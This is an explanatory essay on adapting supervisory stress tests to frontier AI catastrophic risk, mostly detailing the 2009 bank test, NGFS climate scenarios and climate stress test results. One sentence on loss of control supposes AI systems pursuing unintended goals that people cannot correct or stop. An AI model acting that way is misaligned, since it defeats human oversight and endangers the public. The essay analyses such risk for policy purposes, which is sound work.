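# Could supervisory stress testing work for catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

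## What is a supervisory stress test, and what would one for AI developers test?

A supervisory stress test is an exercise in which a regulator sets a hypothetical adverse scenario, such as a deep recession, and the regulator or the firms estimate how it would affect the firms. American bank regulators adopted the method in 2009, during a financial crisis, and still use it. Central banks later extended it to climate change, using shared scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors. Like climate damage, the worst harms that advanced AI might cause would fall mostly on people other than the companies responsible. This similarity motivates the idea of a stress test for the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Whether such a test could work depends a good deal on what it would measure. Bank supervisors built their tests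 around one quantity, a bank's capital.

### Capital, and how the 2009 test worked

A bank owns assets, mostly loans and securities, and owes money to depositors and other lenders. Its capital is the difference between the two. A bank with $100 of assets and $92 of debts has $8 of capital. If borrowers default on $5 of loans, the shareholders bear the loss, capital drops to $3, and the bank can still repay every depositor. If they default on $9, it can't. Regulators usually state capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond.

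In early 2009, investors expected heavy losses at the large American banks but had little idea how heavy. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the other federal bank regulators responded by examining the 19 largest domestic bank holding companies at the same time. Each had more than $100 billion of assets, and together they held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system.

The regulators began with a recession scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2009) described in the design paper for *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. In it, output shrank by 3.3 percent in 2009 and barely grew in 2010, unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010, and house prices fell by 22 percent and then by another 7 percent. Professional forecasters expected 8.8 percent unemployment in 2010 and much smaller falls in house prices. The regulators did not intend the scenario as a worst case. Going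 by forecasters' past errors, unemployment had roughly a 10 percent chance of averaging at least 10.3 percent in 2010. The forecasters' own stated odds implied about a 15 percent chance of growth and unemployment at least as bad as in the scenario.

The next step was the loss model, which converts a scenario into dollar losses. At its simplest, it multiplies the amount a bank has lent in each category by the share that won't be repaid. The regulators gave the banks a range for that share in each category over two years, for example 3 to 4 percent on prime mortgages, 21 to 28 percent on subprime mortgages and 18 to 20 percent on credit cards. A bank could depart from the range if it had evidence that its own loans were different. More than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks reviewing the submissions, as Bernanke (2009), then the Federal Reserve's chairman, described in a speech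 also titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. They corrected over-optimistic assumptions, compared similar portfolios across banks and ran their own models. The estimated losses totaled about $600 billion over two years. The Federal Reserve's results paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), gives a loss rate on loans of 9.1 percent, higher than in any two-year period since 1920, including the 1930s.

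The third step was to work out how much capital each bank would have left. The regulators wanted every bank to end 2010, after the hypothetical losses, with capital above 6 percent of risk-weighted assets, and with common equity (the ordinary shareholders' part, which absorbs losses first) above 4 percent. Bank of America's figures, which Ross, Rhee and Metrick reproduce in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, show the arithmetic:

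- The bank started with $74.5 billion of common equity and $1,634 billion of risk-weighted assets.
- The scenario produced $136.6 billion of losses. The bank had already written off $13.3 billion of that when it bought other firms, and it had (by coincidence) another $74.5 billion of earnings and reserves to set against the rest.
- About $49 billion would therefore come out of common equity, leaving some $26 billion, or 1.6 percent of risk-weighted assets.
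- Reaching 4 percent would take about $65 billion, so this rough sum gives a gap of $40 billion. The regulators, who also took account of taxes and preferred dividends, put the gap at $46.5 billion.

Ten of the 19 banks were short of capital by a total of $185 billion. By May, they had covered most of that through asset sales, conversions of other capital into common equity, and a better first quarter than the scenario assumed, which left $75 billion to raise.

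Each of the ten banks that needed more capital had 30 days to write a capital plan and until November 9, 2009 to carry it out. *The Treasury Capital Assistance Program and the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a joint statement by Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues (2009), offered public capital to any bank that could not find private investors, up to 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets or more on request. For the 19 banks together, 2 percent comes to about $156 billion, twice the remaining shortfall. The Treasury already held $216 billion of preferred shares in these banks.

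Nine of the ten banks raised the capital they needed privately, and no bank applied to the new program. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, could not raise the capital in the markets, so the government put in $7.5 billion in May 2009, partly to fund new car loans, and $3.8 billion in December (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2010).

Treasury officials read the lack of applications as a sign of success. They may be right, but it is hard to separate the effect of the test from that of the government money behind it. Ross and colleagues note that the rating agency Moody's upgraded the debt of the six largest banks in 2009 because it expected the government to support them, and that some critics saw the $100 billion threshold as defining an official list of banks too big to fail. The banks may also have stayed away from the program because of its cost or the stigma. It seems clear that the regulators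 had estimated the size of the shortfall, that most of the banks could find that much money, and that the state could cover the rest.

### Tests that set capital, tests that explore, and tests in reverse

The 2009 exercise produced a one-time buffer. Its American successor is a yearly capital-setting test, in which a bank must hold a larger "stress capital buffer" of loss-absorbing capital the further its capital ratio falls in the scenario. In the 2026 round, the Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against a hypothetical recession with 10 percent unemployment, a 39 percent fall in commercial property prices and a 58 percent fall in share prices. The banks' projected losses were $708 billion, and their combined common equity ratio fell from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, still far above the 4.5 percent minimum. Unusually, the 2026 results will not change banks' capital requirements, because the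 Federal Reserve has frozen the existing buffers until 2027 while it revises its models.

Stress tests that set capital requirements attract lobbying and litigation because every tenth of a percentage point costs banks money. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. One reason for worry is that the more predictable a scenario is, the more easily a bank can arrange its portfolio to suit that scenario and no other, according to the American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios*.

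Supervisors run exploratory exercises to learn about a risk, with no pass mark and no direct capital consequence. The Bank of England (2024) uses both these and capital tests. Every other year, it runs a capital test based on the financial cycle, publishes each bank's result and uses it to help set buffers. It runs exploratory exercises, such as its 2021 climate exercise, for new or structural risks. It will probably publish those results only in aggregate, and they inform supervision, wider policy and the banks' own risk management. An exploratory exercise may therefore change what a bank does, but only if the bank or a supervisor chooses to act on what it has learned.

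In a reverse stress test, the supervisor fixes the bad outcome and the firm works back to events that could cause it. The European Central Bank (ECB) ran one on geopolitical risk in 2026. It required 110 banks to devise a scenario that would cut their common equity ratio by at least 3 percentage points, without assuming any new government rescue, according to *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). About a quarter included a Middle East conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz; others chose a wider war in Ukraine, a crisis over Taiwan or cyberattacks. Some banks needed implausibly severe shocks to produce a fall that large. The ECB thought such a bank either runs little risk or has a model that barely responds to the scenario, and it was worried about the second possibility. Reverse stress tests suit risks with many possible causes and little history, because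 nobody has to agree on one scenario in advance.

### Rare losses, and who pays for them

Stress tests assess tail risk, the risk of outcomes that are unlikely but very damaging. A scenario with a 10 or 15 percent chance is not very far into the tail of the range of possible outcomes. The AI catastrophes at issue are presumably much less likely, though nobody has a forecasting record for estimating the odds.

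A company prices a risk when the risk's expected cost changes what it pays, charges, insures, builds or releases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $1 billion a year. The company might price that risk by paying an insurance premium that reflects the $1 billion, or by delaying a product until it is safer. Describing the risk in an annual report does not count. Now suppose that $990 billion of the damage would fall on strangers who could never recover it from the company. That $990 billion is an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it. The company's own expected cost is then only $10 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. This gap between private and social cost is the main economic reason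 to think that AI developers might take too much risk.

Banks create externalities too. When a large bank fails or stops lending, borrowers and workers who had nothing to do with its decisions suffer. The loss that wipes out the bank's shareholders also sets off this wider damage. That gives bank supervisors an advantage, because a rule that makes the bank hold more capital helps with both.

### Four things an "AI stress test" could measure

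Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic loss, up to human extinction. Such harm could come from misuse, where people use a model to make a biological weapon or mount cyberattacks that they could not have managed alone. It could also come from loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop them. AI-accelerated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, could make these dangers arrive before safeguards are ready.

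A regulator could write a scenario in which criminals steal a frontier model and use it to shut down hospitals and payment systems in several countries for two weeks. It could then use the scenario to measure at least four things.

One kind of test would estimate a bank's losses from an AI shock. In the scenario, businesses that can't take payments default on their loans, and the bank's own systems may be down. This is an ordinary bank stress test with a new kind of shock, and the Bank of England already plans to test firms against AI threats. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, argues that if many institutions rely on AI agents built on the same underlying model, a single fault affects them all at once, and spreading business across more such agents does not help. A supervisor who finds a weakness can require the bank to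 hold more capital or improve its back-up systems, but the test does not oblige the developer whose AI caused the shock to do anything.

A stress test could measure whether a developer would stay solvent if it faced lawsuits, lost customers and could not raise more money from investors. This would show very little about whether its models are safe, because the result would depend on the developer's finances, and a rich developer could pass with a dangerous model.

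A test could estimate **an investor's portfolio losses**. A pension fund, for example, might hold shares in the developer, its chip suppliers, and the hospitals and payment companies under attack. If the fund finds the estimated losses too high, it can sell shares, ask for a higher return or press the developer for better security. Only some of those responses would make the theft less likely.

A stress test could assess harm to the public and the safeguards against it. It would estimate the deaths and lost output in the scenario, then identify what would have prevented them, such as tighter security around the stolen model, earlier detection of the attack, or hospitals that can run without their networks. The result would be an estimate of harm and a judgment on particular safeguards, rather than a capital ratio.

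The analogy with banking is harder to apply to that last kind of test. Bank regulators calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share lost if default happens, and the amount outstanding. A $1 million loan with a 2 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss rate has an expected loss of $8,000. Nagaraj and Lee similarly calculate the expected harm from an AI agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how far the damage reaches. But they find no analogue of capital, because reserves that could cover a bad loan cannot undo an irreversible harm. Their framework instead replaces the capital requirement with the amount of containment around the AI system. They also prove that detection cannot substitute for prevention against irreversible harm, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption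 that review cannot intercept the action in time, and their numbers are only illustrative. The point about capital requires much weaker assumptions. Another $50 billion of equity would let a developer compensate more victims, but it would not make the model any harder to steal.

Catastrophic risk belongs to this fourth measurement, but nearly all of supervisors' experience is with losses to banks and investors. The question is therefore which of the four a regulator's scenario could change, and whether changing a bank's capital, a developer's finances or an investor's portfolio would make the catastrophe any less likely.

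## How did central banks build climate scenarios that run for decades?

The regulators who wrote the 2009 recession scenario could look up how many mortgages and credit card debts had defaulted in earlier recessions. Central banks had no comparable record for climate change. No large economy has tried to give up fossil fuels within 25 years, and no bank has lent money in a world 3 °C warmer than before industrialization, so banks don't know how their borrowers' default rates would respond to either.

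Timing is a second problem. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, called it the "tragedy of the horizon" in a 2015 speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London. Central bankers look two or three years ahead when setting interest rates, and perhaps a decade ahead when considering financial stability. Most of the damage from climate change will come later than that, and a bank that plans three to five years ahead has even less reason to consider it. By the time the damage shows up in banks' accounts, it may be too late to prevent much of it.

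Eight central banks and supervisors founded the NGFS in December 2017 to work on such problems together, and by mid-2024 it had 141 members (NGFS 2024). It published its first scenarios in 2020 and its most recent, the fifth edition (Phase V), in November 2024. The scenarios run to 2100 and cover two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the risk of financial loss from climate policy, new technology or changed demand as economies cut emissions, and physical risk is the risk of loss from heat, floods, storms and other effects of climate change. In November 2025 the NGFS (2025) promised a sixth edition for 2026, but it was not among the latest items on the NGFS publications list in late October 2026.

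### How a policy story becomes a carbon price

Each scenario starts as a few sentences about policy. In Net Zero 2050, governments act at once and global carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around mid-century. In Delayed Transition, governments add nothing to their existing policies until 2030 and then have to cut emissions quickly. Modelers turn the story into emissions limits for particular regions and years. For Phase V, they took into account the policies and pledges that governments had announced by March 2024, as Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*. Nearly everything else stays the same across scenarios. World population reaches 9.5 billion in 2050, and world output grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050, before accounting for any climate damage.

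The limits then go into three integrated assessment models, which join a model of energy and land use to a simplified model of the economy. They work out, mostly in five-year steps, which power plants, vehicles, crops and forests each region would have. The three differ in how they get there:

- REMIND-MAgPIE, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds the path that maximizes welfare, with perfect knowledge of the future.
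- MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, finds the cheapest energy system, also with perfect foresight.
- GCAM, from the University of Maryland and its partners, simulates markets one period at a time, with buyers and investors who don't know what comes next and can turn out to be wrong.

Perfect foresight would normally rule out a surprise change of policy, so the modelers solve the years before and after 2030 separately to keep the delayed policies unexpected.

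All three models represent climate policy mainly through a carbon price. The modelers try a price path, then raise or lower it until emissions meet the scenario's target. The result is a shadow price, which is the cost of avoiding the last ton of emissions that the target requires. Suppose a target requires cutting 10 billion tons, of which 7 billion would cost less than $50 a ton to avoid, while the rest come from steel and cement works and would cost up to $200 a ton. The shadow price is then $200, even though most of the cuts cost less than $50 a ton. A $200 price in a scenario is not a forecast of a $200 tax, because it represents every policy that could produce the same cuts, including subsidies and efficiency standards.

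In the Net Zero 2050 scenario, the world average carbon price in the REMIND-MAgPIE model rises from $98 a ton in 2025 to $294 in 2035 (in 2010 dollars), according to the NGFS (2024) presentation of Phase V. The 2035 price is about $50 higher than in the previous edition because governments had cut emissions more slowly than the modelers expected, leaving less time to reach the same goal.

The three models give quite different results. In the NGFS (2025) report on scenario narratives, the 2050 carbon price for rich countries in the Net Zero 2050 scenario ranges from $450 to $1,500 a ton, depending on the model. Crop prices more than triple by 2050 in GCAM but stay roughly stable in the other two, mainly because GCAM passes the price of farm emissions directly into the cost of growing food. The NGFS publishes all three sets of results so that users can see how much depends on the choice of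 model. But the models share the same population and growth assumptions, so the spread between them probably understates the real uncertainty.

### The damage function

Emissions from the energy models go into MAGICC, a small and fast climate model, which converts them into a path for global temperature. Under the Current Policies scenario, warming reaches about 1.5 °C around 2030, 2 °C around 2050 and 3 °C around 2100. The next step is a damage function, an equation that turns a change in climate into a loss of economic output. A very simple one is

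L = k × T²

where L is the percentage of output lost, T is warming in degrees Celsius, and k is a constant. With k at 1.25, warming of 2 °C costs 1.25 × 4 = 5 percent of output. World output in 2050 would be $281 trillion without climate change, so the loss is about $14 trillion in that year. At 3 °C the loss is 11.25 percent. Squaring the temperature means that each extra degree does more harm than the one before.

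Setting k to 1.25 roughly reproduces the loss of about 5 percent that the NGFS published in Phase IV for Current Policies in 2050. Phase V raised the loss for the same scenario and year to about 15 percent, or $42 trillion. Matching that figure would require a k of 3.75. Changes in the temperature path accounted for only 1.5 percentage points of the increase, and most of the rest came from a new damage function.

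Since its second edition, the NGFS has used statistical functions. Researchers estimate how past economic growth moved with past weather and apply the result to future climates. The earlier function used only average temperature. The new one, from a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz that *Nature* has since retracted, used regional data from 1979 to 2019 and added day-to-day temperature swings, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain.

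It also allowed a climate shock to hold back the economy for up to ten years, and the NGFS (2024) overview of Phase V attributes most of the increase in losses to this persistence. For example, suppose a hot year cuts output by 1 percent. If the economy catches up the next year, thirty hot years in a row leave output 1 percent below normal. If it never catches up, the losses compound, and output is 26 percent below normal after thirty years. The Phase V function lies between these extremes. Ju and colleagues describe the right degree of persistence as unresolved.

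All of these losses are relative to a hypothetical world without climate change. In every scenario, the world economy is still much larger in 2050 than it is today. The functions leave out anything the historical data doesn't contain, such as sea-level rise, heat beyond anything on record and tipping points, where part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. They also leave out future adaptation, which would lower the estimated losses rather than raise them.

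The NGFS estimates the damage from droughts, heatwaves, river floods and tropical cyclones separately. For droughts, heatwaves and cyclones, it reports a bad outcome, the 90th percentile of losses, instead of an average. By these estimates, the four hazards together cost more than 8 percent of world output in 2050 under Current Policies and less than 4 percent under Net Zero 2050. The NGFS warns users not to add these figures to the losses from the damage function, because both may count some of the same floods and storms.

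### Interest rates, countries and sectors

A bank needs interest rates, unemployment and share prices for the countries where it lends, not just a carbon price and a world temperature. The energy models divide the world into 12 regions, or 32 in GCAM, so an algorithm first splits their results by country. It starts with each country's current energy use and moves it slowly toward the regional average. National differences last longer in the disorderly Delayed Transition scenario, where countries reach the average in 2200, than in Net Zero 2050, where they reach it in 2100.

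The country results go into NiGEM, a model of the world economy from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London. In the model, more expensive energy lowers productivity, governments receive the carbon revenue, and central banks adjust interest rates in response to inflation and output.

The modelers chose several of the settings by judgment. In the orderly scenarios, governments put half of the carbon revenue into public investment and repay debt with the rest, while in the others they return all of it through tax cuts. Where policy changes suddenly, the modelers add one percentage point to the risk premium on business investment in 2031 and 2032 to represent a loss of confidence. With these settings, the transition in Net Zero 2050 lowers world output by up to 1.6 percent by 2050, and American share prices fall by 6 to 15 percent when the carbon price takes effect.

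Sector detail comes mostly from the energy models, which cover power, transport, buildings and industry, with some separate results for cement, steel and chemicals. The published chain does not extend to individual companies or loans, and the NGFS's *General questions* page says many financial applications may need additional data and models.

### Seven scenarios in four families

The NGFS sorts the seven Phase V scenarios into four families by their levels of transition risk and physical risk. In the orderly family, governments act early and both risks stay fairly low. In the disorderly family, they act late or inconsistently, and transition risk is higher. In the "hot house world" family, they do too little and physical risk is severe. In the "too little, too late" family, the transition is late and uncoordinated, and warming is serious.

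| Family | Scenario | Warming in 2100 (peak) | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | Net Zero 2050 | 1.4 °C (1.7 °C) | $98 in 2025, $294 in 2035 |
| Orderly | Low Demand | 1.1 °C (1.6 °C) | Rises at once; lower energy demand does part of the work |
| Orderly | Below 2 °C | 1.8 °C (1.8 °C) | Rises gradually |
| Disorderly | Delayed Transition | 1.7 °C (1.8 °C) | As in Current Policies until 2030, then a steep rise |
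| Hot house world | Nationally Determined Contributions | 2.3 °C (2.3 °C) | High enough to meet countries' 2030 pledges, with similar effort afterward |
| Hot house world | Current Policies | 3.0 °C (3.0 °C) | At most $10 in 2030, rising slightly until 2100 |
| Too little, too late | Fragmented World | 2.4 °C (2.4 °C) | As in Current Policies until 2030, then higher only in countries with net-zero targets |

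The labels describe how the transition happens more than how much warming results. Delayed Transition, a disorderly scenario, ends the century slightly cooler than Below 2 °C, an orderly one. The NGFS acknowledged in Phase V that its orderly scenarios had become more disorderly, because emissions had stayed high and the remaining cuts had to come faster.

### What the carbon price does to one loan

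To get from a scenario to a loss, a bank has to finish the chain with its own model of each borrower. Take an imaginary cement company that emits 500,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year, earns $100 million a year before interest and pays $25 million in interest. It has borrowed $50 million of its debt from one bank. (All the dollars here are 2010 dollars, to match the scenarios.)

1. In Net Zero 2050 the carbon price rises by $196 a ton between 2025 and 2035. If the company's emissions don't change, its yearly costs rise by 500,000 × $196, or $98 million.
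2. The company raises its prices and recovers half of that from customers. Its earnings fall by the other $49 million, to $51 million.
3. Before the change, it earned four times its interest bill. Now it earns about twice the bill.
4. The bank's credit model, based on past borrowers, gives a 1 percent yearly chance of default for companies that earn four times their interest and 4 percent for those that earn twice.
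5. If the bank loses 40 percent of a loan when a borrower defaults, its expected loss was $50 million × 1 percent × 40 percent, or $200,000 a year. It is now $800,000.

To price the risk, the bank would have to charge this borrower about 1.2 percentage points more interest a year, enough to cover the extra $600,000. Under the Current Policies scenario, the carbon price is at most $10 in 2030. That would cost the company no more than $5 million a year, so the bank would have little reason to change anything.

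The second step can determine whether the company defaults. If the company can't raise its prices at all, its earnings fall to $2 million, it can't pay its interest, and default is close to certain. If it can pass on the whole cost without losing customers, its earnings don't change. In NiGEM, one of the NGFS's models, half of the carbon price passes directly into consumer prices, while in the NGFS's energy models the prices of energy services reflect all of it. Neither figure is specific to cement companies, so the bank has to supply its own estimate, and two banks could calculate very different losses from the same carbon price.

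Carney's problem also applies here. If the bank made a five-year loan in 2025, the company will repay it in 2030, halfway through the price rise. The 2035 loss matters to the bank only if it expects to keep lending to the cement industry, and it may believe it can stop before the losses begin. Each bank may plan this way, but they can't all get out in time, because somebody has to hold the loans when the price goes up.

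In 2025 the NGFS published a separate set of short-term scenarios, partly to fit the periods over which banks and investors make decisions. Carbon Tracker, a research group on climate and finance, describes four storylines covering 2025 to 2030. The scenarios include extreme weather events in quick succession and let climate shocks interact with the ordinary business cycle, according to ESG Today's *NGFS Releases its First Short Term Climate Scenarios*. They look much more like an ordinary bank stress test, but their shorter horizon leaves out most of the warming that made long-term scenarios necessary.

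### Who decides, and why there are no probabilities

About 70 researchers built or contributed to the Phase V models. Most work at the Potsdam Institute, the Austrian institute, the University of Maryland, the National Institute in London, ETH Zurich or Climate Analytics, a research organization in Berlin. Grants from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the ClimateWorks Foundation made the work possible. The researchers run the models and work with a group of central bankers and supervisors, which Livio Stracca of the European Central Bank chaired for Phase V. The Banque de France provides the secretariat, and member institutions comment on the results.

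The people who supply the science and those who commission it partly overlap. Kotz and Wenz, two of the three researchers behind the Phase V damage function, were also on the modeling team. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes outside review more important.

The NGFS has no power over any bank, and it disclaims liability for any use of its scenarios. Each national supervisor decides whether to run a test, which scenarios to use and what to do with the results. A supervisor can therefore make a test more or less severe without changing the models, by choosing Delayed Transition over Below 2 °C or ending the test in 2030 instead of 2050.

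The NGFS doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. It says that doing so is impossible because of "Knightian uncertainty", which means that there is no sound way to estimate the odds. The uncertainty covers the climate's response, the economic damage, technology, geopolitics and future elections. The NGFS also worries that probabilities would create a false sense of certainty. It instead presents each scenario as an "if–then" statement about the consequences of particular policies.

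This is a reasonable position, but it has a drawback. The regulators in 2009 could put rough odds on their recession, so anyone could judge whether it was severe enough. Nobody can do that for Fragmented World. The $800,000 in the cement example is the expected loss only if Net Zero 2050 happens. To find the overall expected loss, and the interest rate that would cover it, the bank has to decide how likely each scenario is. If it gives Net Zero 2050 a 10 percent chance and assumes no change otherwise, the extra loss is $60,000 a year, which the bank could cover by charging another 0.12 percentage points of interest. A bank that would prefer to do nothing can choose probabilities that justify doing nothing, and nothing in the scenarios would contradict them.

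### What the modelers already had

The NGFS was able to publish its first scenarios less than three years after its founding because other people had already done most of the underlying work.

The NGFS drew on existing climate research, policy records and data. Climate modeling groups have compared their models in coordinated rounds since the 1990s, running a new set of simulations of future climate every few years (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). For population and growth, the NGFS used the middle of the five "shared socioeconomic pathways", which are stories about the world's development that climate researchers had already agreed on and put into numbers. The integrated assessment models also existed already, and their builders had long compared them to see where they differed. Governments had filed their climate pledges with the United Nations, and earlier research projects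 had collected existing climate policies in a database. For physical risk, there were tropical cyclone tracks going back to 1950, maps of flood protection, and several decades of regional data on weather and economic output.

The central banks themselves chose among these materials, connected the energy models to a macroeconomic model, and got supervisors around the world to start from the same few scenarios. Connecting the models took real effort, and the agreement among supervisors was probably more useful than any single number in the scenarios. But the central banks started with well-established physics, measurable emissions, and models that shared a unit, the ton of carbon dioxide, which linked government policy to temperature and to companies' costs. The weakest part was the damage function, for which researchers had to extrapolate from a few decades of modest warming to conditions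 no economy has experienced.

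## What happened when supervisors ran climate tests on banks and insurers?

Between 2020 and 2024, supervisors in France, the United Kingdom, the euro area and the United States each ran an exploratory climate test. They gave banks scenarios based on those of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) and asked how the banks' loans would perform. The French and British tests also covered insurers.

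They were also all bottom-up tests, in which each firm runs the scenario through its own models and reports the result. In a top-down test, the supervisor does the calculation for every firm, using a single model and whatever data it holds. Top-down results are easier to compare, and no firm can make itself look good by choosing mild assumptions. But the supervisor knows less about each loan than the bank does. The bank also learns little from a calculation it didn't do, and the climate supervisors mainly wanted the firms to learn.

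The supervisors' own reports are the best record of these tests: *A first assessment of financial risks stemming from climate change* (2021) from the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers; the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022); the ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022); and the Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024). The table's total of 104 euro-area banks comes from Mazars' *Results of the ECB 2022 climate risk stress test*.

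| Exercise | Firms | Scenarios and horizon | Balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2020–21 | 9 banking groups and 15 insurance groups | Three transition scenarios and one of severe warming, all to 2050 | Frozen until 2025, then free to change |
| UK, 2021–22 | 7 banks and building societies, plus the main life and general insurers | Early Action, Late Action and No Additional Action, 30 years each | Frozen at the end of 2020 |
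| Euro area, 2022 | 104 banks, of which 41 projected losses | A sudden transition over 3 years; three policy paths over 30 years; a flood and a drought with a heatwave, 1 year each | Frozen in the short scenarios, free to change in the 30-year ones |
| US, 2023 | 6 banks | Current Policies and Net Zero 2050 over 10 years; hurricanes and other disasters over 1 year | Frozen |

### How much the firms expected to lose

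The largest losses came from the one transition scenario that included a recession. In the British Late Action scenario, the carbon price stays at $30 a ton until 2030 and then climbs to more than $1,000 by 2050. The sudden change pushes UK unemployment to 8.5 percent. Banks projected that their loss rates would more than double, adding about £110 billion in losses over the 30 years. Their climate-related losses were 30 percent higher than in Early Action, where the carbon price starts rising at once.

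About 40 percent of the £110 billion in losses fell in the first five years of the transition. That is roughly £9 billion a year across seven large lenders, compared with less than £4 billion a year if the losses were spread evenly over the whole scenario. The Bank of England estimated that banks and insurers would lose an average of 10 to 15 percent of annual profits across all the scenarios, and it thought they could absorb the losses from a transition without much damage to their capital.

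No French scenario included a recession, only slower growth. The ACPR measured the "cost of risk", the money a bank sets aside each year for bad loans as a share of what it has lent. In the orderly scenario, this rose from about €1,300 per million euros of loans in 2025 to €1,580 in 2050. In the worst scenario, where the carbon price reaches $917 a ton, it was €1,720. So a badly managed transition cost the six main banks only €140 a year more per million euros of loans than a well-managed one. In the sectors most exposed to climate policy, such as mining and oil refining, the cost of risk tripled. By comparison, it doubled for French banks as a whole in 2020, the first year of Covid. But the most exposed sectors made up less than a tenth of the banks' corporate lending, and the ACPR called the banks' overall exposure "moderate".

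The ECB's short scenario compressed a steep rise in the carbon price into three years. The EU economy still grew by 7.4 percent over that period, compared with 10.5 percent in the baseline. The 41 banks projected about €70 billion of losses from this scenario and the flood and drought scenarios combined. The ECB warned that this figure significantly understated the risk, because the scenario included no downturn, the banks' models barely captured climate, the ECB had not added its own corrections to their results, and the test covered only about a third of the banks' exposures.

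The Federal Reserve published default probabilities rather than total losses in dollars. On average, a corporate loan was 0.3 percentage points more likely to default under Net Zero 2050 than under Current Policies, and a commercial property loan was 1 point more likely. If a bank loses 40 percent of a loan on default, the 0.3-point increase adds $1,200 a year to the expected loss on a $1 million loan. Most of the six banks told the Federal Reserve that neither scenario was really a stress scenario, because the wider economy stayed healthy in both.

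"Moderate" and "bearable" therefore describe what happens when the carbon price rises and little else goes wrong. A bank supervisor would normally want to know what happens if the same shock arrives during a recession, and only the British exercise came close to testing this.

### Floods, storms and the people without insurance

Physical risk was harder to fit into the tests because most of the damage comes after 2050, so the British and euro-area supervisors assumed it would happen earlier. In the Bank of England's No Additional Action scenario, warming reaches 3.3 °C within the 30 years, a level the Bank expected only later in the century. The ECB took the damage its long-term scenario projected for 2050 to 2080 and placed it in 2040 and 2050. One of its short scenarios assumed severe floods across Europe on January 1, 2022, and another assumed a drought and heatwave on the same day. The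 date was unrealistic for a heatwave, but it let banks start from their year-end accounts.

The Federal Reserve tested banks against a hurricane in the Northeast, which it defined by its rarity. In the most severe version, the storm causes losses with a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year, under 2050 climate conditions, and nobody has insurance. Default probabilities rose by only 0.4 percentage points on commercial property loans and 0.1 on home loans. Each bank also chose a second disaster in a region where it had a lot to lose, which raised them by 2.6 and 1.1 points. Using the same hurricane for every bank made the banks easier to compare, but it missed much of what could hurt them.

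The main effect on insurers was a projected rise in claims. French insurers projected that the cost of claims could rise five- or sixfold by 2050 in the worst-hit *départements*, mostly because of drought and flooding. British general insurers projected a rise of about 50 percent in average yearly losses by the end of the No Additional Action scenario, although the Bank of England's staff thought the increase could be up to four times as large.

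The insurers expected their customers to pay. French insurers thought they could recover all of their increased costs by raising premiums by 130 to 200 percent over 30 years. British insurers mostly sell one-year policies, so they can raise prices or withdraw cover as the risk grows. Based on their answers, about 7 percent of the households they insure could end up without cover. Those households would struggle to remortgage, and their homes would lose value.

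An insurer can therefore do well in a climate test because someone else bears the loss. The Bank of England noticed this only because it had asked firms how they would respond, as well as how much they would lose.

### Freezing a balance sheet for 30 years

A supervisor that uses a static balance sheet freezes it for the whole test, so the bank has to assume that it replaces each maturing loan with another just like it. With a dynamic balance sheet, the bank can change what it lends and to whom. The choice between the two makes little difference over two or three years, but over 30 years it can affect the results more than the scenario does.

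Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to oil refineries. In the scenario, these loans lose 0.5 percent a year in the first decade, 2 percent in the second and 4 percent in the third. On a static balance sheet, the bank keeps €100 million in refinery loans throughout. On a dynamic one, it cuts them to €50 million in the second decade and €25 million in the third, and lends the rest to safer companies, where its loans lose 0.5 percent a year.

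| Decade | Loss, static | Loss, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| First | €5 million | €5 million |
| Second | €20 million | €12.5 million |
| Third | €40 million | €13.75 million |
| Total | €65 million | €31.25 million |

Assuming a fixed balance sheet doubles the estimated loss. The result also depends on where the bank lends the money instead. If loans to the new borrowers lose 2 percent a year rather than 0.5 percent, the total loss with a changing balance sheet is €50 million, and leaving the refineries saves the bank much less.

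In the French test, banks moved out of the sectors that the transition would hurt, but some of the sectors that would benefit had higher default rates to begin with. Changing their lending lowered the banks' corporate cost of risk in the worst scenario by only 0.2 basis points (hundredths of a percent), out of about 30. The six main banks also had quite different plans for the same refineries. Two cut lending in line with the industry's decline in the scenario, two hardly cut it, and two left the industry altogether. The ACPR, the French supervisor, suspected that some banks simply matched their lending to the shape of the economy to avoid redoing their projections.

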